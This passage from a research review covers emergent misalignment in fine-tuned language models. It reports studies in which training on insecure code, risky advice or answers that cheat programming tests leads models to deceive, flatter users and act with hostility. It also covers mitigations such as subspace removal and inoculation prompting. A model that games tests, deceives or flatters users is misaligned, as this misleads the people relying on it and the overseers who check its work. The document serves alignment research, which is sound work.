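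Here $L_{\text{topic}}$ measures how badly the model fits the training examples, $x_1$ to $x_m$ are prompts on other subjects, $p_0$ and $p_\theta$ are the probabilities that the original and the new model give to an answer $y$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero if the new model answers the other prompts exactly as the original did. If the original gives a harmful answer 1% of the time and the new model does so 20% of the time, the penalty for that prompt is about .18. The penalty therefore raises the total loss for the broad solution without raising it for bad advice about medicine.

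Zhang and colleagues tested whether a narrow solution might arise without such a penalty. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice, raising and lowering the size of training steps in several patterns. They then looked for runs that had learned the advice better than another run and still behaved better on other subjects.

The largest such advantage was 16 to 17 points out of 100 with the 24 questions from the original work, but only 1.5 to 4.1 points with 200 or more questions, so most of the apparent advantage was noise. Training runs that fitted the financial advice better generally produced worse behaviour elsewhere. These results come from one model and one dataset, but they fit the claim that ordinary training rarely produces the narrow solution.

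### Removing a shared persona subspace

Nadaf tried to prevent the broad change by removing something from the model during training. This first required finding how Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct represents the kind of person who is speaking. The model read the same answer twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as carefully cautious. Since the answer was identical, any difference in the activations had to come from the description of the speaker.

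Nadaf repeated this with many prompts in four subject areas and kept the four directions that best summarised the differences in each area, which together define a *subspace*. The subspaces for different subjects overlapped by 0.51 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two random subspaces of this size would overlap by about 0.0008, because the model's activations have 5,120 dimensions. The model therefore represents a reckless speaker in much the same way whether the subject is code or sport, even before anyone trains it to misbehave.

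During fine-tuning on bad advice, Nadaf removed the subspace from the activations every time the model processed text:

$$h\leftarrow h-VV^{\top}h$$

The columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace. The operation removes only the part of the activations $h$ that lies in that subspace.

Normal fine-tuning produced misaligned answers in 27.7% of cases (95% confidence interval 21.3% to 34.6%, from three training runs). Removing the subspace reduced the rate to 0.0% across all 83 groups of test questions, while removing a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the subspace to the original model's activations, without any fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers in up to 45.4% of cases as the dose increased.

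However, the intervention removed the learned behaviour rather than keeping it narrow. Nadaf also measured *adherence*, which is how much the model still gives the bad advice it learned. The plan required adherence to stay within 5 points of its normal level, but it fell to zero.

| Change to the training | Broad misalignment | Adherence to the trained advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | .902 |
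| Subspace removed from the activations | 0.0% | .000 |
| Subspace removed from the weight updates | 26.6% | .819 |
| Only updates inside the subspace allowed | 11.5% | .507 |

(The last two rows come from a more limited kind of fine-tuning, which produced 26.7% misalignment without any filter.)

In every row, the broad and the narrow behaviour stayed or fell together. This could mean that giving reckless advice on one subject is itself part of the reckless character. But adherence comes from the same alignment scale as the broad outcome, so anything that makes all answers score better on that scale automatically lowers adherence. The study shows that this subspace matters for the broad change in one model, but not whether the narrow habit could have survived without it.

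Other ways of acting on a similar direction can backfire. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering a model away from its persona direction during training raised broad misalignment from 24% to 51%. The experiment used only one training run per condition.

### Eight kinds of misbehaviour

A rate of 27.7% measures how often answers are misaligned but not in what way, so Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark that scores eight behaviours separately: abusive content, hostility to humans, help with weapons of mass destruction, dangerous content, deception, discrimination, made-up facts and flattery. It has 3,202 test items, roughly 400 per behaviour. For each fine-tuned model, the researchers left out items on the subject of its training data, so that a model trained on insecure code would not count as broadly misaligned for writing malware.

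They express a change as a share of the room that was left for things to get worse. If $r$ is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and $r'$ the rate afterwards, the shift is

$$\Delta=\frac{r'-r}{1-r}$$

A rise from 10% to 20% gives a shift of .11, while a rise from 60% to 70% gives .25. The measure therefore makes the same change look larger for behaviours that were already common. This mainly affects deception, which had rates between 46% and 70% before fine-tuning.

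Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets, with one run per combination. The average shift ranged from .565 in Ministral-3-14B to .001 in Qwen3.8-27B. Ministral's answers may have worsened partly because the model became less capable, as it also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions. Qwen3.8-27B may have shifted so little because the fine-tuning method could change only part of the model, which has an unusual design.

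The researchers also asked all 104 fine-tuned models the eight original questions. The resulting rate predicted the overall size of the change well, with a rank correlation of .84, but it was poor at predicting which behaviours had changed. Among 1,317 pairs of models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than .20 on at least one behaviour. The largest difference within a pair was typically .28, compared with .07 when the researchers tested the same model on different samples of items.

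Models trained on insecure code gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions on average, but their measured discrimination shifted by .18. Models trained on incorrect mathematics also scored zero, but their measured deception shifted by .31. As with personality domains, the broad score did not show a change in one of its parts. These changes were narrow side effects rather than narrow lessons that stayed narrow, because nobody had trained the models to discriminate or deceive.

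The zero for insecure code also differs from the drops of 26 to 51 points that Costa and Vicente measured. The two studies used different models and training settings. Nadaf cites *Overtrained, not misaligned* (2026) by Schreiber and Goldstein, who report that emergent misalignment mostly does not appear in models with public weights.

### Differences between questions and datasets

The change also spreads unevenly across questions. Zhang and colleagues tested fine-tuned models on the 24 original questions, 320 questions about harmful subjects and 1,414 everyday ones, with 50 or 100 answers to each. In one comparison, harmlessness scores ranged from 73 on some questions to 99 on others, where the model had hardly changed.

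The model's activations before fine-tuning predicted part of this pattern, explaining 20% to 50% of the differences between questions in new data. The remaining differences may depend on the training data or on chance. The choice of questions can therefore change the score on an eight-question test considerably, as it can on a short questionnaire.

Zhang and colleagues also found that good examples are not always a harmless control. They trained models on either the most popular or the least popular human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The unpopular answers caused more broad misalignment, but the popular ones caused some too.

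The form of the training examples also affects how much broad behaviour changes. Li and colleagues rewrote training data without changing its content, for instance by turning bad medical advice into short computer functions that return the same advice. This reduced broad misalignment by 52.5% on average.

They also compared the directions in which training on different data had moved the activations of Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct. The directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (.77, where 1 means identical), but those for bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice raised its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 15.3%. Nadaf had found that three fine-tuned models changed in nearly the same direction, but all three had been trained on bad advice. Emergent misalignment may therefore be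 several different changes that produce similar results on a broad test.

The length of the answers explains one result but not the misalignment itself. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The first round made the model misaligned, and about 40 safe examples were enough to reverse this. The second round of risky advice had little effect, so the model seemed immune.

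The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made them about equally long, the model lost its immunity and became misaligned again. The study used one model and mostly one dataset, but it shows that the effect of a superficial difference between two training sets can look like a lasting change of character.

### Extreme answers to a personality questionnaire

Emergent misalignment also changes how a model answers personality questionnaires. Costa and Vicente asked GPT-4o to play 100 different characters and answer the 44-item Big Five Inventory ten times as each one. Before fine-tuning, 29.8% of the answers were at either end of the five-point scale. The share was 60.4% after fine-tuning on insecure code and 27.1% after fine-tuning on secure code. A domain score might not show the increase in extreme answers at all, because answers that move towards opposite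 ends of the scale cancel out in the average.

The answers also became less repeatable. The typical spread of a character's ten answers to the same item grew about 4.3-fold after fine-tuning on insecure code and 2.3-fold after fine-tuning on secure code. Since even harmless training more than doubled the spread, researchers who compare answers before and after fine-tuning need to repeat each item many times to detect a change in it.

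### Inoculation prompting

An easier way to limit the spread is to change the instructions in the training data. Two groups independently described this method in October 2025 and called it *inoculation prompting*. They add a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training examples, then leave it out when they test the model.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first tested the technique on two harmless habits by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. When the training examples had no added instruction, the model learned both habits and showed them on other subjects. When every example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

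They then applied it to emergent misalignment with three datasets: insecure code, answers that cheat on a task to get a high score, and unpopular tastes in art, music and literature. Training on each dataset produced broad misalignment. Adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples almost eliminated the broad misalignment for all three, but the models still showed the narrow behaviour they had learned when tested without the instruction.

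Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the examples less surprising. If the model is already likely to produce insecure code when the assistant is described as evil, it can fit the examples without changing how it behaves in general. The security course may work the same way, since it also gives a reason for the flawed code.

The meaning of the instruction matters. An instruction that described code with subtle errors worked, but a very similar one that did not mention the errors had no effect. This suggests that not just any unusual text at the start of the examples would work.

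In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can learn a useful skill without a bad habit that comes with it. In one of four settings, the training answers passed the visible test of a programming problem by cheating. A model trained on these answers with an instruction to cheat later cheated less and solved more problems correctly than a model trained without the instruction. In the other settings, the method reduced reliance on a misleading clue in restaurant reviews, agreement with users' wrong answers in mathematics, and insulting replies in debates. It mostly preserved the intended skills.

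Instructions that made the original model misbehave more also tended to protect better against learning the behaviour. The correlation was between .57 and .90 in four of the five cases. In the fifth, no instruction made the original model cheat, so the researchers could not use this rule to choose one.

The mathematics experiment also showed that praise and agreement, two parts of flattery, can change separately. The training answers praised the user and said that the user's solution was right. Instructions to praise the user made the model praise less, but most of them did not reduce its agreement with wrong solutions. Telling the model that the user was correct usually did reduce that agreement. Replacing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" with "Respond as if the above solution is correct" made the method much less effective.

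Broad tests can miss behaviour that appears only in contexts resembling the training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found this in models trained with inoculation prompts.

### When a narrow behaviour changes alone

Training can change a model's behaviour narrowly without making it broadly misaligned, at least under neutral prompts. This seems to require either a reason for the behaviour within the training data or a penalty for changing behaviour on other subjects, and ordinary fine-tuning on bad examples has neither. Training only part of the model may also help, since Mukherjee and colleagues found that unsafe advice stayed more confined to its topic when they trained only the last layers.

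Most studies of emergent misalignment report a single broad rate and do not try to keep the trained behaviour while preventing the rest, so it is hard to say how often researchers have tested whether a narrow behaviour can change alone. Tan and colleagues kept the trained behaviour and prevented the rest with three datasets, and found that their method also prevented broad misalignment in two other models. Costa and Vicente cite Kaczér and colleagues, who found that safeguards during training reduced emergent misalignment while the model still learned its task. Nadaf's attempt did not meet its own standard for success. These are too few cases to estimate how often a narrow behaviour can change alone, and nearly all of them involve harmful behaviour.

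The dataset of unpopular tastes comes closest to a personality nuance. In one example, the assistant is asked what music it likes and names out-of-tune recorder solos. Training GPT-4.1 on these harmless answers made it broadly misaligned, while training it on popular tastes did not. With the inoculation prompt, the model kept its odd tastes but was much less broadly misaligned.

In that case, a narrow preference changed without a large change in harmful behaviour. But Tan and colleagues tested for misalignment, not for Openness to Experience, the trait that includes a taste for unusual music. The model may also have become keener on strange food or new ideas, and researchers would have to ask it about those to find out.
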